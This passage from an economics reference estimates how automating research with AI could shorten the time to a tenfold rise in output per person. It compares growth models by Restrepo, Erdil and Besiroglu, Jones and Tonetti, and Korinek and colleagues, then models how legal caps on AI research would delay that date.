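Neither β nor λ appears in the rule. β enters the formula only through R*, which is the same with and without automation, so it drops out of the difference between the two dates. λ weakens the effects of the machines and of a growing human workforce equally, so it cancels too. A workforce growing 6% a year would become ten times larger in 38 years without automation, so M = 10 gives the economy that workforce 38 years early. At 1% growth, the head start is about 225 years.

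Doubling β to 6 moves the human-only date from 115 years to 219 years, but M = 10 still saves 38 years. Halving both λ and β leaves the human-only date at 115 years and reduces the saving only to 36 years.

The rule fails when M is large enough for the economy to reach the threshold soon. At 6% growth and M = 1,000, the full formula gives 11.5 years to post-scarcity, while the rule gives zero. For M = 10,000, the full formula gives about a year and a half, while the rule puts post-scarcity 38 years in the past.

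In this regime, if M reaches 10 in 2075 instead of 2035, the economy reaches the threshold only about two years later, about 79 years after 2026 instead of 77. The workforce does most of the research near the end, so the multiplier mainly needs to be in place for the last few decades. The small amount of research lost to the forty-year delay is easy to make up.

### Research labour that grows with computing power

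A lasting rise in the growth of research labour also raises the long-run growth rate, unlike a one-off multiplier. If research labour grows 25% a year instead of 6%, the threshold is about 33 years away, and A eventually grows at 25% ÷ 3, or a little over 8% a year. Dividing ln 10 by that rate gives only 28 years, because it ignores the time growth takes to rise from its initial 2%. After ten years, growth has reached 6.6%.

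A one-off multiplier saves much less time when research labour grows this fast. Adding M = 10 saves nine years, compared with 38 in the slower economy.

The best reason to expect such growth is that machine research may expand with computing power. Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, models an economy with artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as knowing how to do every kind of useful work with some finite amount of computing. Scientific work then comes from two sources that add up:

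scientific work = human work + computing power ÷ computing needed per unit of work

Technology follows the same law as A in the worked example, with λ = 1. Restrepo calls a kind of work a bottleneck if the economy cannot grow without limit unless that work also expands or becomes infinitely valuable. He proves that machines eventually take over part of every bottleneck, because leaving any of them to a fixed number of people would hold back everything else. The ceiling on M disappears, since no essential research task remains for people alone. In the long run,

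growth of technology = growth of computing power ÷ β

growth of output = growth of computing power × (1 + 1 ÷ β)

The second formula gives faster growth because machines also do the production. With computing power growing 25% a year and β = 3, technology grows 8.3% a year and output 33%. If machines already did all research and production today and population stayed constant, output per person would pass ten times its present level in about 8 years instead of 33. Wages would still take 33 years to rise tenfold. Restrepo shows that people end up earning what the computing needed to replace them would cost, and in this version of his model that cost rises only as fast as technology.

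A growth rate of 25% has some historical basis. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computing capacity rose from 10^15 to 10^18 operations per second between 1980 and 2007, or about 26% a year. Capacity has since reached about 10^21, which implies growth of close to 40% a year. At 40%, research in the worked example is automated sooner, after 22 years. These figures measure hardware, though, and translate into research labour only if science keeps its share of it and each task keeps needing the same amount of computing.

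The 33-year date also ignores the transition from human to machine research. It assumes that all research labour grows 25% a year from today, which is impossible while people do most of it. If machine research starts at 1% of human research and grows 25% a year, while human research grows 6%, the threshold is 52 years away. Restrepo's long-run formulas leave out this delay of almost two decades, caused by the small starting share, because they describe an economy after the transition. He does distinguish between gradual automation, which occurs when computing power is scarce, and automation in sudden jumps, which occurs when the necessary algorithms are missing.

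Restrepo concludes that AGI could sustain exponential growth even with a shrinking population, but need not cause a growth explosion, since that would require computing power to grow explosively too. This conclusion depends on his assumption that computing power grows at a constant rate regardless of how much the economy produces.

### Research labour that grows with productivity

Suppose that a richer economy does build more machine researchers. Let effective research labour be proportional to A^θ, where θ is the percentage rise in research labour that follows a 1% rise in productivity. (This θ has nothing to do with the one in the second-wave models or in Almeida and colleagues' equations.) Write r = λ × θ for the strength of the feedback. With λ = 1, the growth equation becomes

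growth rate of A = M × g₀ × A^(r − β)

Feedback pushes the exponent up and rising difficulty pulls it down. Solving for the year in which A reaches X gives

years to the threshold = (1 − X^(β − r)) ÷ ((r − β) × M × g₀)

When r equals β, growth is constant and the answer is simply ln X ÷ (M × g₀).

| Feedback (r), with β = 3 | Years to the threshold, M = 1 | M = 10 | Year in which output becomes infinite, M = 1 |
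|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 16,650 | 1,665 | Never |
| 2 | 450 | 45 | Never |
| 2.9 | 129 | 13 | Never |
| 3 | 115 | 11.5 | Never |
| 3.1 | 103 | 10 | 500 |
| 4 | 45 | 4.5 | 50 |

Here M = 10 divides every date by ten, because nothing in this equation depends directly on calendar time. Research labour grows only when A does, so a tenfold multiplier makes every stage take a tenth as long. In the first regime, M = 10 saved a fixed number of years, because the human workforce was going to grow anyway and the machines only brought that growth forward.

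The calculation for an economy with a growing human workforce must include both that growth and the feedback. If the number of human researchers rises 6% a year and the feedback multiplies their work, then with M = 1 the dates for r = 2, 3 and 4 fall from 450, 115 and 45 years to about 56, 34 and 22 years. The feedback still makes a large difference, but the dates span a far narrower range.

According to Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, a feedback loop makes growth accelerate only if output doubles more than once each time cumulative research inputs double. If output doubles exactly once, growth is exponential at a constant rate. In the worked example, output is research labour, which doubles r ÷ β times for each doubling of cumulative research. At r = 2, research labour keeps growing but each doubling takes longer than the last, while at r = 4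 each doubling takes less time.

The model produces infinite output at a finite date because each doubling of productivity, A, takes half as long as the one before. With r = 4, the first doubling takes 25 years, the second 12.5 and the third 6.25. The infinitely many doubling times add up to 50 years, so A passes every finite level before year 50.

Year 50 is not a realistic forecast. Research labour would be 10,000 times today's at the threshold and a hundred million times today's half a year before the singularity, as economists call the infinite point. Long before then, some input that the equation omits, such as energy or the time it takes to build a chip factory, would stop research labour from following A^4, and the equation would no longer apply. The singularity can also come long after the threshold, with a gap of almost 400 years at r = 3.1.

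### What determines the strength of the feedback

*Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) gives a way to estimate r. It defines explosive growth as world output rising more than 30% above its previous peak in a year, a looser condition than growth towards infinity. In its model, output depends on technology and capital, and society invests part of output in capital and part in research. AI that can do human jobs counts as capital, because an economy can build more of it.

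Let κ be the percentage rise in output that follows a 1% rise in capital. A 1% rise in technology raises output by 1% directly. The extra output pays for more capital, which raises output again, and the total effect once capital has caught up is 1 ÷ (1 − κ) per cent. If research takes a constant share of spending and machine researchers have a constant price, then θ = 1 ÷ (1 − κ), and r exceeds β when

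λ ÷ β + κ > 1

which is the condition that Erdil and Besiroglu derive. They take λ ÷ β = 0.32 from Bloom and colleagues, so growth accelerates without limit if κ is above 0.68.

With today's κ of about one third, the sum is 0.65, and r is only about half of β. This agrees with Trammell and Korinek's finding that automating research alone does not make growth explosive. Whether growth becomes explosive depends on κ rising once machines can do most other work as well. If they could do all of it, doubling the machines would double output, κ would be 1, and the condition would hold for any positive λ ÷ β. Erdil and Besiroglu argue that the condition holds well short of full automation, even with ideas getting harder to find.

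Their second argument needs no research at all. Suppose technology stands still and the economy invests in AI workers that each replace one average American worker. They calculate that output would grow more than 30% a year if

cost of an AI worker ≤ $150,000 × (savings rate)^(10/7)

If the brain performs an estimated 10^15 operations a second, an AI worker would cost about $15,000 at 2023 hardware prices. At that cost, meeting the condition requires a savings rate of 20%, which is ordinary for a Western country. At $50,000 per worker, the required rate rises to 46%. The $15,000 estimate also assumes that software can match the efficiency of the brain, which cannot be determined from hardware prices.

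Erdil and Besiroglu add a third route, in which machines take over many tasks within a few years and output surges once but doesn't grow explosively afterwards. They still put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at only about even, and they warn against confidence in that figure because it requires extrapolating the models far beyond the data used to test them.

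### Tasks that only people can do

A power law such as A^4 assumes that more machines always mean proportionately more research. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones examined when that assumption fails in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (2019), a chapter that underlies much of the later work. As Erdil and Besiroglu summarise it, the chapter treats AI as the latest stage in a long history of automation. Automated research can raise growth or even produce a singularity under certain conditions, but essential tasks that are hard to improve can hold growth down, even when machines do nearly everything else. Economists call this a Baumol effect, after William Baumol, who noticed that services such as live music grow more expensive relative to manufactured goods because musicians do not become more productive. This effect also helps explain why growth has stayed so steady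 through two centuries of automation.

In the feedback equation, a Baumol effect caps M. The examples here assume r = 4, which gives a date of 45 years without a cap, and a constant number of human researchers. If machines can do 90% of research tasks and σ is 0.5, effective research labour cannot exceed 100 times today's level. The feedback continues for 34 years, until productivity has roughly tripled, and then stops. After that, research keeps getting harder while effective research labour stays fixed, so the threshold is not reached until year 196. If machines can do only half the tasks, the feedback stops within 15 years and the threshold is more than 4,000 years away. If they can do 99%, the cap is 10,000 times today's level, which research labour reaches only at the threshold, so the date stays at 45 years.

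The last few per cent of tasks therefore affect the date more than the strength of the feedback does, and they matter even more when the threshold is higher. For X = 100, the economy would hit the ceiling less than halfway to the threshold, even with 99% automation.

### Feedback across a network of sectors

A single equation also treats all research as one activity, although automation is proceeding much faster in software than anywhere else. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the single equation with an innovation network, in which research and automation in one sector make research in others more productive. For example, better software might help engineers design better chips, and better chips can run more AI researchers.

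The paper distinguishes two feedback loops. In the technological loop, advances pass from one research sector to another and eventually return to the sector where they began. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more research. Growth becomes explosive when the two loops together are stronger than diminishing returns to ideas. This is the r > β condition extended to feedback through every sector.

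A two-sector example, simpler than the paper's model, shows why the network matters. Suppose software research has a difficulty of 1 and a feedback on itself of 0.8, while all other research has a difficulty of 3 and a feedback on itself of 2. Neither sector could sustain its own growth, because feedback falls short of difficulty by 0.2 in software and by 1 elsewhere. Now suppose progress in software boosts other research with a strength of 1, and progress elsewhere boosts software with a strength of 0.3. Growth accelerates if the product of the two boosts is larger than the product of the two shortfalls. Here 0.3 is larger than 0.2, so growth accelerates. If either boost were halved, the product of the boosts would drop to 0.15 and growth would fade.

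Davidson and colleagues calibrate a simple simulation to trends in AI progress. In it, full automation of software research and just 5% automation in other sectors produce a singularity within six years. Output would rise tenfold before then, because it passes every finite level on the way to a singularity.

The result is striking because people still do 95% of the research outside software, which one would expect to hold everything back. But the six-year figure assumes that software research is already fully automated, which it is not yet, even by Anthropic's own index. The sketch above also suggests that such results can depend heavily on the links between sectors, which are harder to measure than progress in software. The equations that produce the singularity leave out how slowly firms adopt new technology.

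Software is probably the strongest part of the loop. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* compares how fast AI software has improved with how fast the number of researchers improving it has grown. If software improves faster than the workforce grows, and the supply of AI researchers rises in step with software efficiency, r exceeds β within that field. Forethought judges that this is probably the case and that progress could accelerate within months even with fixed computing power. Tadepalli's central estimate is also just above the threshold for acceleration. Both estimates cover only AI research, so the links in the network matter a great deal for post-scarcity.

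Davidson and colleagues report that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if task automation advances fast enough. The ceiling formula shows roughly how fast that is in the worked example. With σ = 0.5 and a constant number of human researchers, the ceiling on M must rise at least as fast as A^3 to keep growth from slowing. For each 1% rise in productivity, at least 1.5% of the tasks still left to people must then be automated. By the time output has risen tenfold, people could be essential to no more than about 3% of research. Growth would therefore slow if automation stalled at 90%, even if it got there quickly.

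### The case against explosive growth

Forecasts of AI's effect on growth differ widely. Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, contrast the economist Daron Acemoglu, who expects AI to add less than 2% to US GDP over ten years, with forecasters who think growth could exceed 30% a year. In the worked example, a one-off gain of 2% brings the threshold forward by one year, while sustained growth of 30% a year would reach it in about eight years. Views differ partly by profession. Clancy and Besiroglu, in *The Great Inflection?*, note that many people working on AI expect a drastic change once machines can do most cognitive work, while many economists are more cautious.

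Samuel Hammond replied to Erdil and Besiroglu in the Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023). He expects AI to speed up scientific progress and perhaps raise growth dramatically for a time, but he struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30% a year. His main objection is that explosive growth follows from a "knife-edge" assumption. In the simplest such model, output is proportional to capital raised to some power. Growth eventually dies out if that power is slightly below 1, but output accelerates toward infinity if it is slightly above 1. A forecast that depends on such a small difference is of little use.

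Erdil and Besiroglu's paper already contained a partial reply. Because research adds to the returns from capital, their condition holds for any κ above 0.68, not just at a single value. Their calculation with AI workers also produces 30% growth with constant returns. Hammond knows the first argument but thinks it assumes too much. He expects the 0.32 they take from Bloom and colleagues to fall towards zero unless there is a major technological breakthrough. If he is right, the minimum κ rises towards 1 and the knife edge comes back. He cites the finding that ideas are getting harder to find, but 0.32 already accounts for that. His objection holds only if research gets harder faster than it has so far, and past data can't show whether it will.

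The knife edge affects the date of reaching a threshold much less than either side suggests. In the worked example, raising r from 2.9 to 3.1 changes growth from fading to explosive, but the threshold arrives only 26 years sooner, after 103 years instead of 129. The two paths eventually diverge enormously, but mostly after output has risen tenfold.

Hammond instead favours the economist Thomas Philippon's finding that productivity grows by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, with rare breaks when a technology such as electricity arrives. Growth by constant amounts is the r = 2 case in the same table. If output per person rises each year by 2% of today's level, it takes 450 years to reach ten times that level. Hammond expects AI to increase the yearly amount, and a tenfold increase would shorten the wait to 45 years. The date therefore depends heavily on the size of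 the break, even on a view this sceptical of explosive growth.

He also makes a version of the second-wave argument, that increasing returns in one industry don't necessarily mean increasing returns for the whole economy. For example, what a pizzeria has learned about making pizza won't help much once its customers want hamburgers.

The rest of Hammond's case concerns demand. Output has to end up with consumers, who have only 24 hours in a day. He points out that a Starbucks barista in Washington earned $17.47 an hour although machines can already pour coffee, because richer customers will pay for a person. On this view, spending keeps moving to whatever people still do, and growth slows to the pace of that work. In support, Hammond quotes Aghion, Jones and Jones, who found that the same effect can prevent explosive growth when machines automate the production of ideas. Erdil and Besiroglu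 consider the preference for human work a weak objection, because those who raise it may underrate an AI that could really do such jobs.

Whichever of them is right about 30% growth, the demand argument is a weaker objection to a date for post-scarcity. Hammond expects living standards to level off at an "absurdly high" plateau once material wants are met. An economy that stops growing because people have what they want has reached post-scarcity by most definitions, and the plateau affects the calculation only if it lies below the chosen threshold. The worked example also doesn't require explosive growth to reach that threshold within a working lifetime. At a steady 10% a year, a third of the rate Hammond doubts, output per person rises tenfold in 23 years.

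## Allowing for the steps between ideas and output

The dates so far assume that output per person rises in proportion to A, the index of useful ideas, with no delay. For the bakery chain, that would mean ten times as much bread per person on the day the test kitchen finished the last recipe. But each bakery has to buy new ovens and learn the new methods, and someone still has to serve the customers. Steady growth of 2% already reflects these steps, because the economy builds capital and adopts ideas at its usual pace. If automated research speeds up the flow of ideas, output falls behind. Dates without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

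### Building the capital

More productive workers need more machines to work with. In the standard model, where capital earns a third of all income,

output per person = constant × A × (capital ÷ output)^(1/2)

and, in the long run,

capital ÷ output = share of output invested ÷ (depreciation + growth of output)

Suppose the population is constant, 5% of capital wears out each year, and the share of output invested stays the same. If growth rises from 2% to 15%, the denominator in the second formula rises from 7% to 20%, so the ratio of capital to output falls to 35% of its old value. The square root of 0.35 is 0.59, so output per person ends up 41% below the level we would expect from A alone.

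An economy growing at 15% makes up this loss in three and a half years. The actual delay is slightly shorter because the ratio takes time to fall, so the threshold moves from 15 years away to 18. At 5% growth the delay is also about three years, because slower growth leaves capital less far behind but takes longer to make up the loss.

Output takes longer to adjust to a sudden jump in A. If A rose tenfold overnight in an otherwise static economy, output would immediately rise to 4.6 times its old level but would reach only 7.7 times that level after twenty years.

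### Adopting the ideas

Ideas also spread slowly. In *AI and Our Economic Future* (*Journal of Economic Perspectives*), Jones (2026) uses electricity as a precedent. Factories that had run on steam had to reorganise production, and sometimes move, before they benefited from small electric motors. Jones also cites Solow's 1987 remark that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics.

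The obvious way to allow for a ten-year adoption lag is to add ten years to the date, but this overstates the delay, because output continues to grow at its old rate in the meantime. The rule for countries that automate late, written more simply, applies here too:

extra years = lag × (1 − old growth ÷ new growth)

If growth starts at 2%, a ten-year lag between ideas and output delays post-scarcity by 6 years when growth rises to 5%, and by 8.7 years when it rises to 15%. The lag causes no delay if growth stays at 2%.

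| Growth of A | Years to ten times today's output, from A alone | With slow capital | With a ten-year adoption lag | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 115 | 115 | 115 | 115 |
| 5% | 46 | 49 | 52 | 55 |
| 15% | 15 | 18 | 24 | 27 |

(Compounding once a year instead of continuously changes the 46 to about 47 and the 15 to about 16.)

At 15% growth, the two delays together nearly double the time to post-scarcity. Neither delay changes the date much if post-scarcity would be a century away without them.

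### Weak links in production

Tasks that resist automation can hold down output long after capital and adoption lags have ended. Growth economists call these tasks weak links. Jones points out that a desktop computer today has 100 million times more transistors than people had access to in the 1970s, but its user is not 100 million times more productive, because a person still has to decide which hypothesis to test.

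Jones explains the mechanism with one task that is easy to automate, one that is hard, and an elasticity of substitution, σ, of 0.5. Suppose the bakery chain spends half its money on baking and half on serving customers. If baking becomes ten times as productive and serving does not change, output is

1 ÷ (0.5 ÷ 10 + 0.5) = 1.8 times its old level

Even unlimited baking would only double output. As baking improves, serving's share of spending rises from 50% to 91%, so further improvements in baking add little.

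Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, give the general formula. If machines become infinitely productive in a part of the economy that accounts for a share s of spending,

output rises by a factor of (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

Software is about 2% of US GDP, so making it infinitely productive would raise output by only 2% at σ = 0.5. Making half of all paid labour infinitely productive, or about a third of GDP, would raise output by less than a fifth at σ = 0.3, the value Jones and Tonetti prefer, but would more than triple it at σ = 0.75. A tenfold increase in output would require infinite productivity in 54% of the economy at σ = 0.75, 90% at 0.5 and 99.5% at 0.3.

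The formula would underestimate the gain in output over decades because it assumes that displaced workers don't move into the remaining tasks. If the people who did the automated third of the work moved into the other jobs and were as productive as the people already there, output at σ = 0.3 would rise by nearly half instead of less than a fifth, even with no extra capital. Jones and Tonetti present the formula as a warm-up exercise, and their full model lets workers move.

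### The Jones and Tonetti model

In the full model, a firm automates a task when a machine becomes the cheaper way to do it. The two cost the same at that moment, so the switch itself saves nothing, and the gain comes later as machines improve faster than people. Jones and Tonetti estimate that in US private business since 1950, machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people at the tasks each performs. In the computer industry the gap is 9.5 points. They calculate that if firms had automated no further tasks after 1950, 87% of the growth in total factor productivity up to 2023 would not have happened.

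These estimates depend heavily on ChatGPT's judgments about past automation. Jones and Tonetti asked its Deep Research tool to list the essential tasks in each industry and judge what share of each was automated in past years. They call this step heroic. If the true pace of automation was half what ChatGPT reported, the lower bound for private business falls from 3.6 points to 0.1.

The forecasting part of the model adds research. With Q for the stock of ideas,

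growth rate of Q = constant × (research spending)^λ × Q^(−β)

machine productivity at a task = Q^4.13 × (how well the task suits machines)

human productivity = Q^0.5

Jones and Tonetti set λ to 1 and β to 3, as in the worked example, but here β applies to Q. Q initially grows only 1% a year, while output per person grows 2%. Research takes a fixed share of output, so the machines that make goods cheaper also make research cheaper. More ideas lead to better machines, which take over more tasks and raise output. Higher output then pays for more research.

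Whether this loop fades depends on a single number:

Φ = (λ ÷ β) × (0.5 + 4.13 × capital's share of income ÷ labour's share)

If Φ is below 1, growth settles at Φ × population growth ÷ (1 − Φ), and if Φ is above 1, growth becomes explosive. In the baseline, capital's share of income settles at about 36% and Φ is 0.95, so with population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth is 19%. But Φ is so close to 1 that the economy takes a very long time to reach that rate. Growth starts at 2% in 2020 and reaches only 2.5% by 2075, and income in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been without the acceleration. By rough extrapolation, income reaches ten times its 2020 level around 2110, compared with 2135 if growth stayed at 2%.

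The long-run growth rate deserves little trust. If capital's share settled at 42%, its 2023 value in Jones and Tonetti's data, Φ would be 1.16 and growth would be explosive. The near-term path is more reliable. Jones and Tonetti also simulate one economy where machines eventually do every task and another where people keep 3% of tasks forever. Growth explodes in the first and falls towards the rate at which people improve in the second, but the two paths are indistinguishable for the first 75 years.

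The date changes far more if machines throughout the economy are assumed to improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. The exponent 4.13 would then become 9.96 and Φ about 2. Growth would start at 4.2%, pass 6% by 2030 and approach 10% by 2040. Income would pass ten times its starting level after about 28 years and, unless some essential tasks always needed people, become infinite shortly before 2060. The simulation starts in 2020, but the economy has not sustained growth of 4% a year since then, so it is fairer to count the 28 years from now.

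Jones and Tonetti label their draft of March 2026 preliminary, and the numbers have changed between versions. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, quotes a figure of 4% more output by 2040. Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) describes a fastest case with 13% growth by 2040 and objects that even this is too slow. The blogger expects at least 30% by then, believing that machines will take over tasks earlier than Jones is willing to imagine. Jones and Tonetti extrapolate the timetable of automation from the past, and their historical data cannot settle this disagreement about it.

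Jones summarizes in the journal article that growth could exceed 5% a year if AI eventually removes almost all the weak links, but that waiting for the last of them delays the large gains. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) states the short-term conclusion in its title.

### Three scenarios for 2030

*Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) includes a much faster case. The paper comes from the Anthropic Institute, and Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* credits the model to the company's economics team. Korinek's Bank of England keynote, *Transformative AI* (2026), lists his posts at both the University of Virginia and the Anthropic Institute. Jones has been a paid employee of Anthropic since 30 June 2026, on leave from Stanford, although his journal article was already in proof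 when the company approached him. Korinek, Jones and colleagues used Claude as a research and writing assistant and say the views are their own. Anthropic has an interest in how people see AI's economic effects, but the equations are public and anyone can rerun them.

The paper attaches no probabilities to its scenarios. Each one is a set of assumptions about how much work AI can affect, how widely firms use it and how much it helps:

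gain in total factor productivity ≈ labour's share of income × share of tasks AI affects × share of that work where firms use it × gain where they do

In the middle scenario, this is 0.6 × 0.30 × 0.40 × 0.45, or about 3%. (The 0.45 is in logs, equivalent to a 57% gain.) GDP rises by more than that because automation also raises the return on capital, which attracts investment. The capital stock grows by 3% for every 1% rise in what capital earns before depreciation. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock in 2030 is 56% larger than it would be without AI.

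| Values for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of that work where firms use AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where they do | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| GDP above the path without AI | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Years to ten times today's output per worker, if that growth lasted | 111 | 45 | 15 |

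The last row is this report's own calculation. It subtracts labour force growth of 0.33% a year, which matters in the modest scenario but hardly at all in the extreme one.

Almost none of the extra growth comes from new ideas. Korinek and colleagues use the semi-endogenous equation with λ = 1 and a β of 2.86, and assume that AI does not change research's share of GDP. AI therefore speeds up research only by making the economy richer. In the extreme scenario, research spending ends up roughly a third higher than without AI. This would eventually raise the stock of ideas by 10%, but the stock is only 0.6% higher by 2030. The paper also leaves out any effect of new ideas on AI, so Korinek and colleagues regard their estimate of the research effect as a lower bound.

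This makes 15% a poor rate to extrapolate. Growth is that fast in 2030 because firms are in the middle of handing over cognitive work, and the supply of such work is limited. Cognitive occupations employ 62.4% of US workers. If machines did all of that work in unlimited quantities, with σ = 0.5 and as much capital as anyone wanted, the ceiling formula from the section on research labour would give

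(1 − 0.624)^(−2) = 7.1 times the output without AI

Ordinary growth would have to supply the rest of the tenfold rise. If output per worker grew at 1.67% a year, the paper's figure for an economy without AI, the threshold would be at least 21 years away rather than 15. If the productivity gain and the supply of capital stayed as they are in the extreme scenario, completely automating cognitive work would multiply output by only about 2.4, and the threshold would be 87 years away. Robots that took over physical work would raise this limit. Korinek and colleagues leave such robots out, which is largely why they stop at 2030.

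In the extreme scenario, practically all the extra output goes to the owners of capital. Labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%, which leaves total labour income almost the same as it would have been without AI. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026) reports that Anthropic's economists say the next year or two could show which path the economy is on. But unrelated shocks could hide the early signs, and the scenarios diverge sharply only towards 2030.

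### Is 4 to 5% a better baseline?

In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), the economists Moll and Imas take 4 to 5% annual growth as the reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years. That is close to the substantial scenario and well above Jones and Tonetti's cautious case.

The ceiling on cognitive work provides a test of the number. Growth of 4.5% for 15 years would leave output about 1.5 times as high as growth of 2% would. Automating cognitive work could supply that increase even with the limited capital and productivity gains of the extreme scenario, where the ceiling is 2.4. Growth of 10% for 15 years would need a factor of 3.3, which exceeds that ceiling, and growth of 15% would need 7.0, which is close to the most that unlimited automation of cognitive work could supply. A year or two of double-digit growth is therefore compatible with the model, but 15 years of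 it would require either extraordinary gains in cognitive work or machines that also do much of the physical work.

On this test, growth of 4 to 5% looks sensible as long as robots remain far behind software, but less so if adoption is slow. Korinek and colleagues assume that AI use spreads along an S-shaped curve, starting in mid-2026 at 10% of the work it could affect. If their curves continued beyond 2030, use would pass 90% in 2032 in the extreme scenario, 2035 in the substantial one and around 2045 in the modest one. If capabilities advanced quickly but adoption was modest, growth could easily stay below 4%.

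The time to post-scarcity depends more on growth after the baseline period than on growth during it. Fifteen years of 4.5% growth would roughly double output per person. Reaching ten times today's level would then take another 81 years if growth fell back to 2%, or another 36 if it stayed at 4.5%.

### Faster output without new recipes

Output can also grow quickly when general research adds little or nothing. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) is a simulation anyone can run online with their own assumptions. In it, investment buys computing power and pays for research on chips and AI software. As effective computing power grows, AI can take over more kinds of work and supply more digital workers for each kind, and part of the extra output goes back into AI. In bakery terms, the chain gains bakers and ovens very quickly, but the only recipes that improve are those for building robot bakers. *GATE*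 leaves out productivity growth from research unrelated to AI.

It does include several of the delays described above. Expanding the capital stock faster costs more, tasks complement each other, and users can add a resource that nobody can produce, such as land. Other modelling choices make the date earlier. A hypothetical planner makes all investment decisions to maximise the value of future consumption, and in the standard version knows in advance how AI will develop. Real investors know much less, and an optional setting lets users model their uncertainty.

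Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, goes further and holds technology fixed. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* assumes that robots and computers can already do every job and asks how fast the economy could then grow. Binder uses government input-output tables, which record how much steel, machinery and electricity each industry needs to make its products. Combining these with data on equipment and how fast it wears out gives the highest rate at which all industries together could expand if they reinvested everything they made. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Grilo, 2026) reports Binder's main result, that output would double roughly every year.

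At that pace, output rises tenfold in 3.3 years. If people consumed a fair part of it, output would double in about two years and rise tenfold in 6.6. Binder expects the economy to need several years first to shift from services towards mining and heavy industry. Much of the extra output would also be machine tools and metal for further factories, so consumption would have risen less than tenfold by the time output had risen tenfold.

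Grilo objects that the analysis shows such an explosion is possible but does very little to establish how likely it is. The objection is fair, because the estimate starts from complete automation, and the main dispute is whether and when that will happen. Jones and Tonetti's model also produces explosive growth once machines do everything, but they expect the last weak links to remain for decades. Binder's calculation starts after those links are gone. If growth stayed at 2% until complete automation in 2045 and output then doubled every two years, output would reach the threshold in about 2051, plus the time needed to shift to heavy industry. Moving complete automation to 2065 would delay the threshold by nearly twenty years.

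### Counting each bottleneck once

A forecaster who allows for many causes of delay can easily count one of them twice. The most likely one is work that only people can do, because it can limit both research and production. Suppose unlimited machines would multiply research labour by 100, but experiments need human technicians, so the forecaster lowers the multiplier to 10. In the worked example with research labour growing 6% a year, this moves the date from 40 years away to 77. The forecaster then counts the same bottleneck again, assuming that output rises only with the square root of A because some work still needs people. A now has to rise a hundredfold, which moves the date to 192 years away.

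The second correction is right only if production has its own bottleneck, such as nursing or plumbing, that the new ideas do not relieve. The multiplier already includes the effect of the shortage of laboratory technicians.

The data may already reflect a real bottleneck in production. Estimates of β usually come from total factor productivity, which measures how much ideas have raised output across the whole economy. A large improvement in baking that left serving unchanged would have raised that measure only a little. If A is total factor productivity, a tenfold rise in A therefore already allows for weak links like those in the past. The rise needs a further discount only if automated research concentrates its discoveries on fewer tasks than human research did. If A counts designs or patents instead, the rise needs the full discount.

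Published growth paths may already include the effects of automation or slow adoption, which should not then be added again. Jones and Tonetti's path includes the effect of automation on research, so multiplying their research spending by a separate M would count that effect twice. The 5.4% growth in Korinek and colleagues' substantial scenario already assumes that firms use AI for only 40% of the work it could affect. At that rate, post-scarcity arrives in 45 years, and adding a ten-year adoption lag would wrongly delay it by about seven more.

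## Modelling a limit on what AI may do

The automated growth paths so far assume that machines may do any work they can do cheaply. Governments could instead keep AI under human supervision, bar it from some kinds of work, or leave it without legal rights. Each limit changes the path of effective research labour, S, in the growth equation, and some also reduce the labour available for production. All the limits here are permanent. A pause needs a different calculation because it ends. Dates without a named source are this reference's own calculations.

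### A cap on the research multiplier

The simplest limit caps the research multiplier, M, at a fixed value. Suppose automation would otherwise make research labour, S, grow 25% a year, while the number of human researchers grows 6%. With no cap, the worked example reaches the threshold in about 33 years. If the law caps M at 2, machines can never do more research than people. Once M reaches the cap, S grows only as fast as the human workforce, so the example takes about 104 years to reach the threshold.

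| Cap on M | Year in which the cap starts to bind | Years to the threshold | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 104 | 70 |
| 10 | 12 | 77 | 44 |
| 100 | 24 | 43 | 10 |
| None | – | 33 | – |

The strictest cap binds within four years, but most of the productivity loss comes much later. In year 33, productivity is 2.4 times today's level under that cap and ten times without it. A cap above about 560 would not change the date, because the economy would cross the threshold before M reached the cap.

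Laws are more likely to reserve tasks for people than to set a value of M. The ceiling formula for partial automation converts the share of tasks reserved into a cap on M. If σ is 0.5, reserving a tenth of research tasks for people caps M at 100 and delays the threshold by 10 years. If σ is close to zero, the same rule caps M at 10 and delays the threshold by 44 years. A cap of 2 corresponds to reserving half of all research tasks when σ is close to zero, or 71% of them when σ is 0.5.

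A limit on computing power has a different effect, because it fixes the amount of machine research instead of its ratio to human research. Suppose machines may do only as much research as human researchers do today. At first M is 2, as under the strictest cap, but the human workforce keeps growing, so the machines' contribution soon becomes trivial. The machines bring the threshold forward by about six weeks, compared with 11.5 years under a cap on the ratio.

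The cap also has to apply everywhere, because S includes research abroad. If ideas cross borders freely, capping M at 2 only in the countries that do half the world's research delays the threshold by just three years, from 33 years away to 36.

### A limit on autonomy: the RAND model

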